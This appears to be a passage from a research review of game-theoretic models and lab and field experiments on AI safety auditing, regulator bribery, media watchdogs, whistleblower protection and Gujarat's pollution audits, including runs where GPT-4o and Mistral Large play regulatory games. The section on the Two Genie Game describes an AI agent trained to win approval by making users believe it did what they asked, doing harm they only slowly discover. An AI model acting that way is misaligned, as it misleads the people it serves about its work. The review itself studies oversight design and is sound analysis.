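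Unsafe companies develop faster, so they usually beat a safe rival to market, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow down to half the safe speed. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and nobody detects it, companies as a group do better with safety once the risk of disaster exceeds one-third. Left to themselves, however, they choose safety only when the risk exceeds about 78%. Bova and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, and their main example, with a risk of 60%, lies inside it.

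### Why bounties fail

The government can pay auditors in two ways. Under bounty pay, an auditor receives a payment g only for catching an unsafe company. Under vigilant pay, every auditor receives g, but the government takes it back from any auditor that has missed an unsafe company.

| Companies are | Bounty pay, good auditor | Bounty pay, poor auditor | Vigilant pay, good auditor | Vigilant pay, poor auditor |
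|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | rH | rL | rH + g | rL + g |
| Always unsafe | rH + g × pH | rL + g × pL | rH + g × pH² | rL + g × pL² |
| Safe only under a good auditor | rH | rL + g × pL | rH + g | rL + g × pL² |

(The squares arise because companies race in pairs, so an auditor with two unsafe companies has to catch both to keep its vigilant pay.)

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. A company that sees a good auditor works safely, so the auditor has nobody to catch. The good auditor gets −1 because it paid for its tools, while a poor one gets 0. Raising the bounty, g, doesn't help because g isn't part of the good auditor's payoff. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies go back to unsafe work.

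The bounty of 1.2 that Bova and colleagues use is also too small to make auditors start investing. Even if every company is unsafe, a good auditor spends 1 to earn an expected 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 in bounties. With a bounty above 1.67, auditors would start investing when the market is unsafe, but they would stop once companies reacted.

In the inspection game, firms couldn't see in advance whether an inspector would check, so there were always some cheats to catch. In this model, companies can see the auditor's quality, so they never cheat when the auditor is good.

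### Paying auditors unless they miss something

With vigilant pay, an auditor can earn money from deterrence. If companies are safe only under a good auditor, being good pays better when

rH + g > rL + g × pL²

which rearranges to

g > (rL − rH)/(1 − pL²)

The numerator is the extra cost of being a good auditor. With the values above, the threshold is 1, and Bova and colleagues set g at 1.2. If poor auditors could detect half of unsafe companies, they would keep their pay a quarter of the time even without investing, and the threshold would rise to 1.33.

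If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, good auditors earn more than poor ones only if the payment exceeds 1/0.36, or about 2.8. If companies are always safe, poor auditors earn 1 more than good ones at any level of g. This second case is a weakness because, as long as every auditor is good, companies that are always safe earn the same as companies that are safe only under a good auditor. Companies can therefore drift from conditional to unconditional safety, audit quality then falls, and unsafe work becomes profitable again. Back-checks on the auditors' work would fix this, since they penalise poor auditors even when there is no unsafe work to find.

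### How often a small population is honest

The simulations have 50 auditors and 50 companies. Players very rarely try a different strategy, so the simulations spend nearly all their time in one of six states, in which all auditors are of one kind and all companies follow one strategy. When a single player does try a different strategy, it either dies out or takes over that player's population.

The chance that it takes over is the fixation probability. For a newcomer that earns the same as everybody else, it is 1 in 50, or 2%. If the newcomer always earns d more than the others, and β (beta) measures how strongly players respond to differences in payoff, it is

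(1 − e^(−βd))/(1 − e^(−50βd))

With βd at 0.1 this comes to 9.6%, and with βd at −0.1 it falls to 0.07%. Bova and colleagues use the fixation probabilities for every possible step between the six states to calculate the stationary distribution, which is the share of time that the populations spend in each state in the long run. Unlike most results from the replicator equation, it doesn't depend on where the populations start.

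In the long run, auditors don't invest under bounty pay, and companies behave as though there were no auditors. In the dilemma zone, vigilant pay leads many auditors to become good and many companies to become safe, though drift keeps either group from staying that way permanently.

The contrast may be less sharp than the charts suggest. Bova and colleagues print a β of 0.02, at which a payoff gain of 1 raises the fixation probability only from 2% to 3.1%, and a loss of 1 lowers it to 1.2%. Auditors who respond this weakly would quite often be good by chance, even under bounty pay. If there are no good auditors at all, auditors must be responding more strongly than the printed β allows.

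Vigilant pay can also lead to what Bova and colleagues call overregulation. Outside the dilemma zone, companies as a group would gain from taking the risk, so auditors who slow them down reduce welfare. In their example, language models carry a disaster risk of about 50%, and skipping precautions makes development four times as fast. At that speed, safety is better for companies as a group only if the risk exceeds 75%, so auditing would mostly be overregulation. This calculation counts only the effects on the companies. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the social benefit of having AI sooner, the case for auditing became much stronger.

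Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that does the auditing itself and detects equally well. The government removed all unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone but caused far more overregulation, because it continued to enforce where enforcement deterred nobody. Private auditors stop investing there, since 1.2 is well below the 2.8 they would need. One reservation, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge, is that the few very large companies at the frontier may plan ahead rather than copy their peers.

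### What a bribe would change

The auditors in this model may miss unsafe work, but they always report what they detect. Bova and colleagues mention collusion as a problem for future research and warn that auditors paid by bounty might fabricate violations, but they model neither. The extension below, which adds a bribe, is original to this report.

Suppose a good auditor has caught an unsafe company, and the company offers a bribe b to hide the result. Hidden cheating is later discovered with probability m. Under vigilant pay, an honest auditor keeps g, while a silent one expects b + (1 − m)g. The auditor therefore expects to earn more by staying silent whenever b is greater than mg. If g is 1.2 and m is 0.25, any bribe above 0.3 meets this condition.

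Under bounty pay, an auditor who stays silent gives up the whole bounty, even if nobody discovers the deal, so the same payment of 1.2 protects against any bribe below 1.2. Bounties are therefore better at stopping auditors from taking bribes to hide what they find, although they are worse at getting auditors to invest in detection.

The company in the main example can afford a large bribe. It competes for a prize worth 100 per unit of time. If it races a safe rival undetected, it expects 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60, where 0.4 is the chance of avoiding a disaster. If the auditor reports it, it has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth about 33. It would therefore pay up to 27 for the auditor's silence, assuming company and auditor payoffs are in the same units.

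Pay for vigilance alone would have to be at least 27 to match that offer, even if every hidden case came to light. But once that pay reached 2.8, auditors would start to invest where they deter nobody. A separate penalty P for proven collusion avoids this problem, because the condition for honesty becomes m(g + P) ≥ b and the government can raise P without raising honest auditors' pay.

### Users who trust only effective regulators

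In *Both Eyes Open*, the government decides what auditors earn, but the public can also influence this by refusing to use AI systems that nobody has checked properly. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) models users who adopt or avoid a system, developers who build safe or unsafe systems, and regulators who enforce the rules or cut corners.

Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of safe developers and z the share of effective regulators. Safety costs a developer 0.5, and an effective regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5 if users have adopted its system, so a developer does better by being safe when the expected fine, 1.5xz, exceeds 0.5. In the basic version, a regulator receives the same funding whether or not it does its job, so it always does better by not doing it. Raising the fine has no effect because no regulator imposes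 it.

Alalawi and colleagues first try rewarding regulators who do a good job. In their equations, however, the reward is a bounty that goes only to a regulator that catches an unsafe developer. The reward is 1.5 after subtracting the cost of imposing the punishment, and enforcement costs 0.5. Regulators therefore do better by regulating effectively when 1.5x(1 − y) exceeds 0.5, where x is the share of users who adopt and y is the share of developers who are safe. Once all users adopt, the populations circle around 67% safe developers and 33% effective regulators.

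This is the inspection game again. Once every user adopts, the shares move in a loop whose size depends on where they start. Alalawi and colleagues call this a stable limit cycle, but such a cycle would attract nearby paths. From other starting points, users never come to trust the systems and nobody regulates. The state in which users trust, developers are safe and regulators cut corners is unstable according to the paper's own eigenvalues, although the paper lists it as stable. A developer in that state would save 0.5 by becoming unsafe.

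Conditional trust works better. Users can see regulators' reputations and adopt a system only if its regulator is effective. A regulator receives its funding of 4 only if users adopt the system, so cutting corners saves it 0.5 but loses it 4. Although Alalawi and colleagues don't derive the condition, their equations imply that full cooperation is stable if the funding exceeds the cost of effective regulation and the fine exceeds the cost of safety. Unlike the bounty, the regulator's incentive remains when every developer complies, because users would still leave if the regulator cut corners.

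The simulations fit this condition. When effective regulation cost 0.5, conditional trust led to safe development and wide adoption. When it cost 5, more than the funding, conditional trust was not enough. It can even leave users worse off, because they refuse unsafe systems that would still have brought them some benefit.

Nobody in this model can lie, because every regulator's reputation is accurate. If a regulator that cuts corners could pass as effective with probability h, it would lose only (1 − h) × 4 on average. Honesty would then survive only while h stayed below 87.5% at an enforcement cost of 0.5, or below 25% at a cost of 3.

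Bribery would be harder to deal with, because a regulator can do all the visible work and still hide one result. A developer saves 0.5 by cheating. If there is no reward for catching it, the regulator loses nothing by staying quiet and avoids the cost of punishing the developer, so a tiny bribe is enough to keep it quiet and users continue to trust both. With a net reward above 0.5 per catch, the bribe would have to be larger than what the developer saves by cheating. The government would pay nothing while all developers complied, so the reward could usefully be combined with conditional trust.

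### Journalists who investigate developers or regulators

Conditional trust requires somebody to tell users which regulators are effective. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, give this job to commentators, who are the watchdogs. A commentator can investigate at a cost K and always be right, or guess and be wrong with probability w. A correct recommendation brings a reputational gain G, and a wrong one brings a loss L. If y is now the share of users who follow recommendations, investigating pays when

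y × w × (G + L) > K

Suppose everybody follows recommendations, guesses are wrong half the time, and L is 1. If an investigation costs 0.5, commentators will investigate for any positive G. If it costs 5, G has to exceed 9.

In one version, commentators investigate developers, so an unsafe developer loses its customers. The state in which commentators investigate, developers are safe and no regulators are effective is stable if investigating has a net benefit for commentators and a developer's sales revenue (4) exceeds the cost of safety (0.5). The paper's list of stable states omits this one and includes another that its table of eigenvalues rules out.

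In the other version, commentators investigate regulators. Cooperation by all four groups is stable if commentators profit from investigating, the regulator's income from adoption exceeds its enforcement cost, and the fine exceeds the cost of safety. Stable cooperation requires fewer conditions when commentators investigate developers directly, and regulators are unnecessary if those investigations are cheap enough.

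Both results depend on the assumption that a guess is equally likely to be wrong however many developers are safe. But a commentator could call every system safe without investigating, and the chance of error would then equal the share of unsafe developers. With G and L both at 1 and K at 0.5, commentators would investigate only if more than a quarter of developers were unsafe. They would stop investigating when unsafe developers were rare, as the watchdogs do in the three-population model.

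In the model, commentators can be careless but cannot be bribed. If they could be, a developer would have to offer more than G + L, which is 2 with these values, for a false endorsement that brings in sales of 4. A developer planning ahead would rather spend 0.5 on safety, but one whose system had already turned out to be unsafe would pay the bribe.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game. In each run, four copies of the same model acted as commentator, user, developer and regulator. Each received the full table of payoffs and chose once, without communicating with the others. The prompts labelled the choices "Option A" and "Option B" so that words like "trust" wouldn't influence the answers.

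The copies acting as commentators investigated when the reputational gain was high enough. Even with no gain, they investigated more when the loss for mistakes was larger. When commentators investigated developers, developers were mostly safe and regulators always cut corners, as the equations predict. When commentators investigated regulators, most regulators still cut corners, contrary to the prediction, and developers were unsafe more often. GPT-4o investigated more than Mistral Large did.

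These runs are weak evidence about evolution because each game lasted a single round, so players could not learn or copy each other. They mainly test whether a language model can choose well from a table of payoffs. The regulator's task was harder when commentators investigated regulators, because effective work then benefited the regulator only if commentators and users also did their part, and it had to guess whether they would.

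### When users pay for the news

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents another version, without regulators. Users can always adopt, never adopt, follow a free outlet whose recommendations are random, or pay for an outlet that is right 90% of the time. A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe system and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one.

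At a price of 0.05, paying for the good outlet beats never adopting if more than 30% of developers are safe, and it beats always adopting if fewer than 88% are. When the share of safe developers rises above 88%, users stop paying for news and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then return and news becomes worth buying again, so the good outlet limits unsafe development but never ends it permanently.

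If every user reads the good outlet, a safe developer makes a sale 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. With each sale worth 0.4, being safe is more profitable only if safety costs the developer less than (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.32.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tested about 1.17 million combinations of starting shares. In 38.6% of them, developers ended up unsafe and users stopped adopting. In one example, the cycle continued when half of the developers started out safe, but collapsed when 45% did. Smaller populations that occasionally experimented at random could recover from such a collapse.

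They report that cooperation survives if safety costs less than about 0.25 and news costs less than about 0.35. The second limit looks too high. With their payoffs, once news costs more than about 0.21, buying it is never the user's best choice, whatever the share of safe developers. The paper's replicator equations contain an extra factor that belongs only in the two-strategy version, which may explain the difference.

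### Users who check for themselves

All these models treat adoption as a single decision, but people who use an AI system every day can also check its output as they go. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, a user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt without checking and others never adopt. The rest check and stop adopting if the system proves unsafe, and some of these check less often after three good rounds or three bad ones.

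If all users adopt without checking, only the official fine can deter unsafe development, so it has to exceed the cost of safety, 0.5. Bashir and colleagues also ran simulations with a fine of 0.1. With that fine, an unsafe developer who meets a user who checks makes one sale and loses the customer, which leaves it with an average of (4 − 0.1)/10 = 0.39 per round. A safe developer earns 3.5. Because this gap is so large, safe developers earn more on average once about 11% of users check, even if the rest adopt without checking.

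Repeated dealing causes this result, because in a single round the unsafe developer would earn 3.9 and come out ahead. The paper's commentary suggests that longer relationships call for larger penalties, but its inequality implies that they call for smaller ones. Tirole had warned that long relationships help an inspector and a firm keep a secret bargain, but here a developer who cheats a user loses the relationship.

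In the simulations, the outcome depended on the cost of a check. When the cost was low, developers became safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety and checking rose and fell in cycles, and at 1.0 users eventually stopped adopting and developers stayed unsafe. Even low-cost checks don't keep developers safe permanently if the fine is below 0.5. Users who never check earn slightly more while all developers are safe, so their share grows until too few others are checking.

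Users can't report anyone in this model, and any unsafe developer whose system they adopt automatically pays a fine. A bribed regulator would lower the expected fine, but checking would still work because users check to protect themselves.

### Rewards and fines of different sizes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, study AI companies that can produce true or false information. A government that regulates pays a company F for true information and fines it αF for false information, where α (alpha) sets the size of the fine relative to the reward. If y is the share of users who adopt the information and z the share of regulators who are active, true information pays better when

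y × (sales revenue + reputation at stake) + z × F × (1 + α) > cost of true information

Only the sum of the reward and the fine affects the company. A reward of 3 with a fine of 1 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with a fine of 3. Because the two terms are added in Li and colleagues' inequality, either could be enough to curb misinformation if it were large, although they conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives can do so alone. A strong reward and fine would work without users, as long as the government always found it worthwhile to regulate.

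Li and colleagues leave both the reward and the fine out of the government's payoff. If the government had to fund the reward, the split between the two would matter, because regulating a fully honest industry would cost it 3 per company under the first scheme and 1 under the second. It might then stop regulating under the first scheme just when companies had become honest.

Two other assumptions favour honesty. The government suffers a loss whenever it fails to regulate, even if all the information is true, which removes the usual tie between regulating and not regulating. Companies earn nothing from users who adopt false information. If it brought in sales, the threshold for honesty would be higher.

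None of the six models covered so far lets anyone pay an inspector or watchdog to stay silent. They differ in who can mislead others and what decides the outcome.

| Model | Who can mislead others | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bova and colleagues | Companies, if the auditor misses their unsafe work | Vigilant pay exceeds the extra cost of good auditing, adjusted for poor auditors' detection |
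| Alalawi and colleagues | Developers, but regulators' reputations are always accurate | With conditional trust, funding exceeds the cost of enforcement and the fine exceeds the cost of safety |
| Balabanova and colleagues | Commentators who guess | Reputation at stake times the chance of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of investigating |
| Correia da Fonseca and colleagues | The free outlet, and sometimes the paid one | News and safety are both cheap enough, and enough developers start out safe |
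| Bashir and colleagues | Developers, until a user checks | The fine exceeds the cost of safety, or enough users check |
| Li and colleagues | AI companies | Revenue, reputation, reward and fine together exceed the cost of true information |

### An AI system that audits itself

In *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), the audit takes place inside the AI system, so there is no inspector for a company to bribe. Two kinds of AI agent compete for the same users. One seeks approval, because its training rewards it when users believe it has done what they asked. The other scores every possible action, including refusal, for harm and picks the one with the lowest score. The second agent is less convenient, but users talk to each other and gradually learn how much harm the first one does.

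Under certain assumptions about how readily users listen to one another, the self-auditing agent very probably takes over once its share of users passes a critical level. Below that level, users drift back to the agent that seeks approval. The community also has to reach the critical level before its shared resources run out.

The self-auditing agent always follows its own scores, so it cannot misreport them for a bribe. But the scores may leave out something the community cares about. Suppose an action reduces deceit by 1 and increases greed by 3, and the audit counts only deceit. The agent records an improvement of 1, while a community that cares equally about both is worse off by 2. Lewis-Sandy finds that once the self-auditing agent is dominant, users don't go back, whether or not its audit reflects their values. Even if it does, the community can be locked into harm that appears only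 after the agent has become dominant.

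## Laboratory experiments with people and with language models

Most of the published models use assumed values for bribes and fines, because people in real trades hide what they pay. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets every payoff and watches what people do. The participants are usually students and the sums are small, but the experimenter can change one payoff at a time and see whether behaviour shifts at the threshold given by the equations.

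### Sparing the person who pays

Kaushik Basu's proposal to punish only the official who takes a harassment bribe worked well under the standard learning rule. Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013) tested the proposal in *Letting the Briber Go Free* with 360 students in Hyderabad, India. Half played officials and half played citizens entitled to a service. Each pair played once, for real rupees.

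If the official asks for nothing, the official and the citizen each end up with 500. The official can instead demand a bribe of up to 200. A citizen who refuses is left with 50. She can also pay without reporting it, in which case the bribe is exposed 5% of the time, or pay and report it, which raises the chance to 40%. An official who is exposed ends up with 200, and one who isn't ends up with 450 plus the bribe.

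The game had four versions. In the first, the law punished both the citizen and the official. In the second, it punished only the official and refunded the bribe. The third also let an official who escaped punishment after a report spend 50 to take 150 from the citizen. The fourth kept this retaliation but dropped the refund.

| Version | Officials who demanded a bribe | Average demand | Citizen's average gain from reporting a bribe of 150 |
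|---|---|---|---|
| Both punished | 38% | 152 | −35 |
| Only the official punished | 24% | 135 | +52.5 |
| With retaliation | 38% | 149 | +13 |
| With retaliation, no refund | 27% | 148 | −30 |

(The last column follows from the payoffs and, in the bottom two rows, from how many officials chose to retaliate.)

When the law stopped punishing citizens, the share who paid a bribe and reported it rose from 25% to 59%, and the share who paid without reporting it fell from 58% to 19%. The share of officials who demanded a bribe changed less, falling from 38% to 24%. With 45 officials in each version, that is a drop from 17 to 11, which could be chance.

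Retaliation undid much of this. An official who cares only about money would never retaliate, since it costs 50 and brings in nothing, yet 44% of officials chose to. Even at that rate, reporting a bribe of 150 paid slightly better than silence. But citizens had to guess the rate, and fewer of them reported.

Abbink and colleagues suggest that refunds may be unnecessary, because removing the refund made no significant difference once officials could retaliate. This is weak evidence, because they never tested removing the refund without retaliation, and because citizens in the no-refund version reported about as often as when the law punished both sides. The first version gives better evidence that people report for reasons other than money, since citizens there still reported in a quarter of their decisions even though reporting lost them money at every possible demand.

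Collusive bribes respond differently. When Engel, Görg and Yu punished only one side in a game of that kind, corrupt exchanges became more frequent.

### Rewards that make partners distrust each other

An authority probably has to pay for information to break up a collusive deal. Abbink and Wu (2017), in *Reward self-reporting to deter corruption*, offered participants a reward for reporting their own bribes. The reward strongly deterred bribes and corrupt favours when both the client and the official could claim it, but had no significant effect when only one of them could.

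The reward worked best when participants didn't know whether they would meet again. This agrees with the discount-factor formula for informers, since someone with little future business to lose will inform for a smaller reward. The size of the difference is less certain. An earlier version of the paper (Wu and Abbink, 2013) described rewards as only weakly effective between partners who expected to keep dealing with each other, but *Three experiments on corruption* (Wu, 2017) reports that they roughly halved the number of bribes in both repeated and one-off dealings.

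The weak result for one-sided reporting is harder to reconcile with the theory, in which the authority needs to tempt only one partner. But the theory assumes the other partner will stay silent. At a discount factor of 0.9, the inspector in the three-population model needed a reward of more than 25.2 to inform on a firm she trusted. Suppose she now thinks there is a 20% chance each year that the firm will inform on her. The future bribes are then worth only 7.2 to her, so any larger reward is enough, and the prospect of a penalty lowers the figure further. The firm can make the same calculation about her, so when both can report, a little suspicion on either side increases the other's.

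Experiments on cartels also point to distrust. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) compared three policies. Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised prices. Participants used the fines to punish one another, even at a cost to themselves, which presumably discouraged undercutting. Leniency for those who reported reduced the number of cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Rewards lowered prices to the competitive level.

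In the 2009 version of the paper, Spagnolo, Fridolfsson and colleagues add that participants systematically reported cartels once there was a reward. They also found differences between sessions in Stockholm and Rome, and suggest the best enforcement policy may depend on culture.

A follow-up experiment contradicts part of the theory of leniency. Aubert and colleagues had argued that reduced fines matter only if the expected fine is already large. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which the first party to report got immunity. A high fine then deterred cartels strongly, even when the authority had no chance of finding them itself, because participants feared that the others would report them. The three-population model probably undervalues amnesty because it leaves out this fear. It includes only the 1.2 that an amnesty saves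 the inspector in back-checks, but if the firm might confess first, the amnesty could save her the whole penalty of 6.

Firms in a cartel are already tempted to undercut one another, but a factory and its tester have no such conflict. Abbink and Wu's result is therefore more relevant to inspectors than evidence from cartels.

### Bribing the person who punishes

*Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues, 2017) describes a public goods game in which people decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. A leader can punish those who pay too little. When group members could bribe the leader, contributions fell by 25%.

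Giving the punisher more power lowered contributions here, although it usually raises them in such games. Kofman and Lawarree's point about fines suggests that people will pay more to avoid punishment when a leader can punish more harshly. Bribes helped cooperation in the model by Liu and colleagues because they attracted people into enforcement, but a leader who already has the power to punish doesn't need that incentive.

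Anti-corruption measures such as transparency worked under some conditions. Where leaders were weak and the fund's economic potential was poor, they reduced contributions further. One possible reason is that openness also tells people how many others are cheating. The watchdog models have no room for this effect, because they count only the loss that exposure inflicts on the colluders. (Participants who had grown up in more corrupt societies also accepted more bribes, so a result from one student population may not hold in another.)

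Higher wages can also reduce bribe-taking. van Veldhuizen varied the wage of participants who played officials and could favour a briber at a charity's expense. Experienced officials on the low wage accepted 91% of bribes on average, compared with 38% for those on the high wage. In the payoff equations, a wage makes a difference only if an official who is caught loses it. Well-paid officials may also feel less entitled to extra money, but none of the equations include this effect.

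### Protecting whistleblowers

Retaliation against a citizen happens once, but an employee who reports her manager has to keep working with him. Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, studied the employee's situation with 147 students in Hamburg, in groups of a manager, an employee and an outsider.

The manager can embezzle, which earns him 50 and costs the outsider 90. The employee sees what he does and can report him. A report costs him 70 if he has embezzled and 10 if he hasn't. He can then send the employee up to 60, which the experimenter triples, and she decides how much to give back. Alternatively, he can take up to 30 from her. Immunity means he can't take money from an employee who has reported him. Anonymity means he learns of the report only after choosing whether to send or take money.

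| Protection | Employees who would report embezzlement | Employees who would report an honest manager | Managers who embezzled | Managers who entrusted money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% | 30% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% | 34% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% | 26% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% | 17% |

If we ignore false reports and what happens afterwards, embezzling pays only when the chance of a report is below 50/70, or about 71%. Without protection, the chance was almost exactly at that threshold, and 41% of managers embezzled. Protection raised the chance above the threshold, and embezzlement fell.

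False reports rose as well. Immunity covered anyone who reported, truthfully or not, so an employee who expected her manager to take her money could prevent it by accusing him. *Whistle-Blower Protection*, an experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, also found that easily obtained protection increased both true and fraudulent reports, and that the fraudulent ones weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate. In the three-population model, this would lower q, the chance that a report succeeds. Stricter protection, based on facts rather than belief, reduced the problem.

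Cooperation seems to have suffered because managers mistook silence for loyalty. Managers whose embezzlement had gone unreported were more willing to entrust money than managers who had been reported, although silent employees were no more likely to give back more than they had received. Employees with both kinds of protection reported every case of embezzlement, so no manager saw this apparent sign of loyalty, and trust fell to half its level under anonymity alone.

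Trust given in return for silence works much like a non-cash bribe, although nobody has to propose a deal. An employee who keeps quiet can therefore gain a benefit b without being paid for it.

Harm to cooperation is possible but not established. Trust was significantly lower under both protections together than under anonymity alone, but not significantly lower than under immunity alone, and only 19 managers played the anonymous versions. Everyone also played eight rounds without immunity before playing eight with it, so experience may explain some of the apparent effect of immunity.

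### Language models as users, developers and regulators

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replaced the students with language models. They gave the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' model to GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which had also played the media game. In each run, three copies of one language model acted as user, developer and regulator. The copies could not communicate and played either one round or ten.

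In that model, conditional trust means adopting a system only if its regulator is effective. It makes full cooperation stable if effective regulation costs 0.5, but not if it costs 5, which is more than the regulator's funding of 4. The two language models behaved as follows in single rounds with conditional trust.

| Cost of effective regulation | Game-theoretic prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
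|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Trust, safe development, effective regulation | Mostly as predicted | No trust, unsafe development, lax regulation |
| 5 | No trust, unsafe development, lax regulation | Leaned towards trust and compliance | As predicted |

Mistral Large's departure is easier to defend, because universal distrust is also a Nash equilibrium when the cost of regulation is low. No player gains by being the only one to cooperate. All three players earn nothing in that equilibrium, but in a single round a player cannot learn what the others expect. GPT-4o's departure is harder to explain from the payoffs, because a regulator that did its job at a cost of 5 accepted a loss it could have avoided.

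The theory usually predicts that, without conditional trust, users adopt, developers are unsafe and regulators are lax. Users played by GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt, and regulators played by GPT-4o enforced the rules more often when the reward for catching unsafe developers was higher. Players run by Mistral Large tended to cooperate fully even when regulation cost 5, so the regulator received a payoff of −1 when it could have had 4.

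Over ten rounds, GPT-4o came closer to the theory. When playing developers and regulators, it cooperated at first and then less, and when playing users, it trusted little throughout. Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues warn in their abstract that conditional trust may damage the "social pact", but in single rounds that warning fits only Mistral Large. When they gave one of the players a short personality description, such as "risk-averse" or "strict", both models mostly ended in distrust and defection, including GPT-4o at payoffs where it had otherwise cooperated.

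Like the media game, these runs test how language models respond to a payoff table, not how companies behave. The copy that plays the developer has no customers or investors, and a low score has no consequences for it. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the answers reflect both the payoffs and patterns in the training text, such as public wariness of AI. If so, a model could match real behaviour because its training text described that behaviour, even if the payoffs had no effect.

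The results would matter more directly if organisations used language models to draft or run regulation, a use Buscemi and colleagues have in mind. But developers have since released much stronger models, which may play differently. Players also cannot bribe one another in the game, so the runs provide no evidence about collusion.

### Which thresholds hold, and which motives are missing

The experiments with people support the direction of change that the thresholds predict, but give less support for a sharp switch. Reporting rose when the reporter no longer faced a fine, embezzlement fell when reports became likely enough to make it unprofitable, and rewards worked best on partners with an uncertain future together. But under the replicator equation, a population ends up all honest or all corrupt depending on which side of a threshold it is on, and no group of participants became uniform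 in this way. In Hyderabad, 62% of officials asked for nothing even when the law punished both sides, although demanding the maximum bribe would have earned them the most on average. A one-shot game can test a payoff difference, but it gives participants no time to copy one another, so it cannot test cycles, basins of attraction or drift.

Some of the restraint probably comes from guilt. In *When and Why Contexts Predict Unethical Behavior* (Wang and Chen, 2021), 250 students in Wuhan played a bribery game with the same payoffs under different descriptions. Students who played it as a story about college scholarships were much less likely to act corruptly than those who played it in neutral terms, a difference that a model with only monetary payoffs would not predict.

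Guilt is easy to add to the model. In the first example of a bribed inspector, the bribe was 3 and the penalty 6, so honesty was the better choice if the chance of exposure was above one half. If guilt feels as bad to her as losing 1, the threshold falls to one third. Inspectors may also feel more guilt than firms, because *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026), which covers nine countries, found that people considered taking a bribe less acceptable than offering one. But guilt can't prevent neutral drift, since an inspector whom nobody tries to bribe has no bribe to feel guilty about. Colleagues who compare incomes can't see guilt, so they may copy a bribe-taker who regrets taking the money.

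The watchdog's cost k can include retaliation, as long as the modeller doesn't rule it out as irrational. At the rate seen in Hyderabad, the average cost of retaliation to a citizen who reported was about 40 rupees, more than a quarter of a typical bribe.

Loyalty is harder to classify because it can discourage or encourage honest reporting. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes corruption as a contest between different scales of cooperation. A tester who hides a reading for a factory she has visited for ten years is cooperating with its manager at the public's expense. The same loyalty could lead her to report the factory if she felt it towards the people living nearby.

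## Field evidence on paid auditors, public complaints and whistleblowers

From 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors could be lenient out of loyalty to the plant, because they wanted its contract again the next year, or both, and the two motives are hard to tell apart. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that changed these rules for about half of 473 plants. The trial closely resembles the first example in this report, which also involves smokestacks.

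### Readings just under the limit

Under the old rules, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

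To find the true levels, Duflo and colleagues sent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at a sample of plants that were still under the old rules. For soot and other airborne particles, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

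The colleges' readings were widely scattered, which is evidence that the auditors' readings bunched under the limit because of false reporting. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too. Across all eight pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors favoured figures just under the limit because a spotless result might attract attention.

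### Four changes in one package

The new rules changed four things, and each has a counterpart in the three-population model.

| Change | What happened in Gujarat | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The research team chose each plant's auditor, and the plant could not replace her | Lowers b, because leniency no longer wins future contracts |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | Lowers b, because the plant no longer pays for the report; may raise S, because the auditor has a larger fee to lose |
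| Back-checks | Engineering colleges re-measured 20% of readings without warning, typically ten days later | Raises a from about zero to 0.2 |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000 | Raises S |

Any one of these changes could fail on its own. In the model, a corrupt inspector loses 1.2 on average from back-checks, which is less than the 4 she gains by taking a bribe (3) and skipping the work (1). If the authority removes the bribe without adding back-checks, she still gains 1 by skipping the work. If it does both, she gains 1 but loses 1.2 on average, so she does better by working honestly.

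Duflo and colleagues defend the package on similar grounds. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or take a side payment and report as before, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors weren't randomly assigned. The researchers also had too few plants to test each change separately, so the trial measures only the combined effect of the four.

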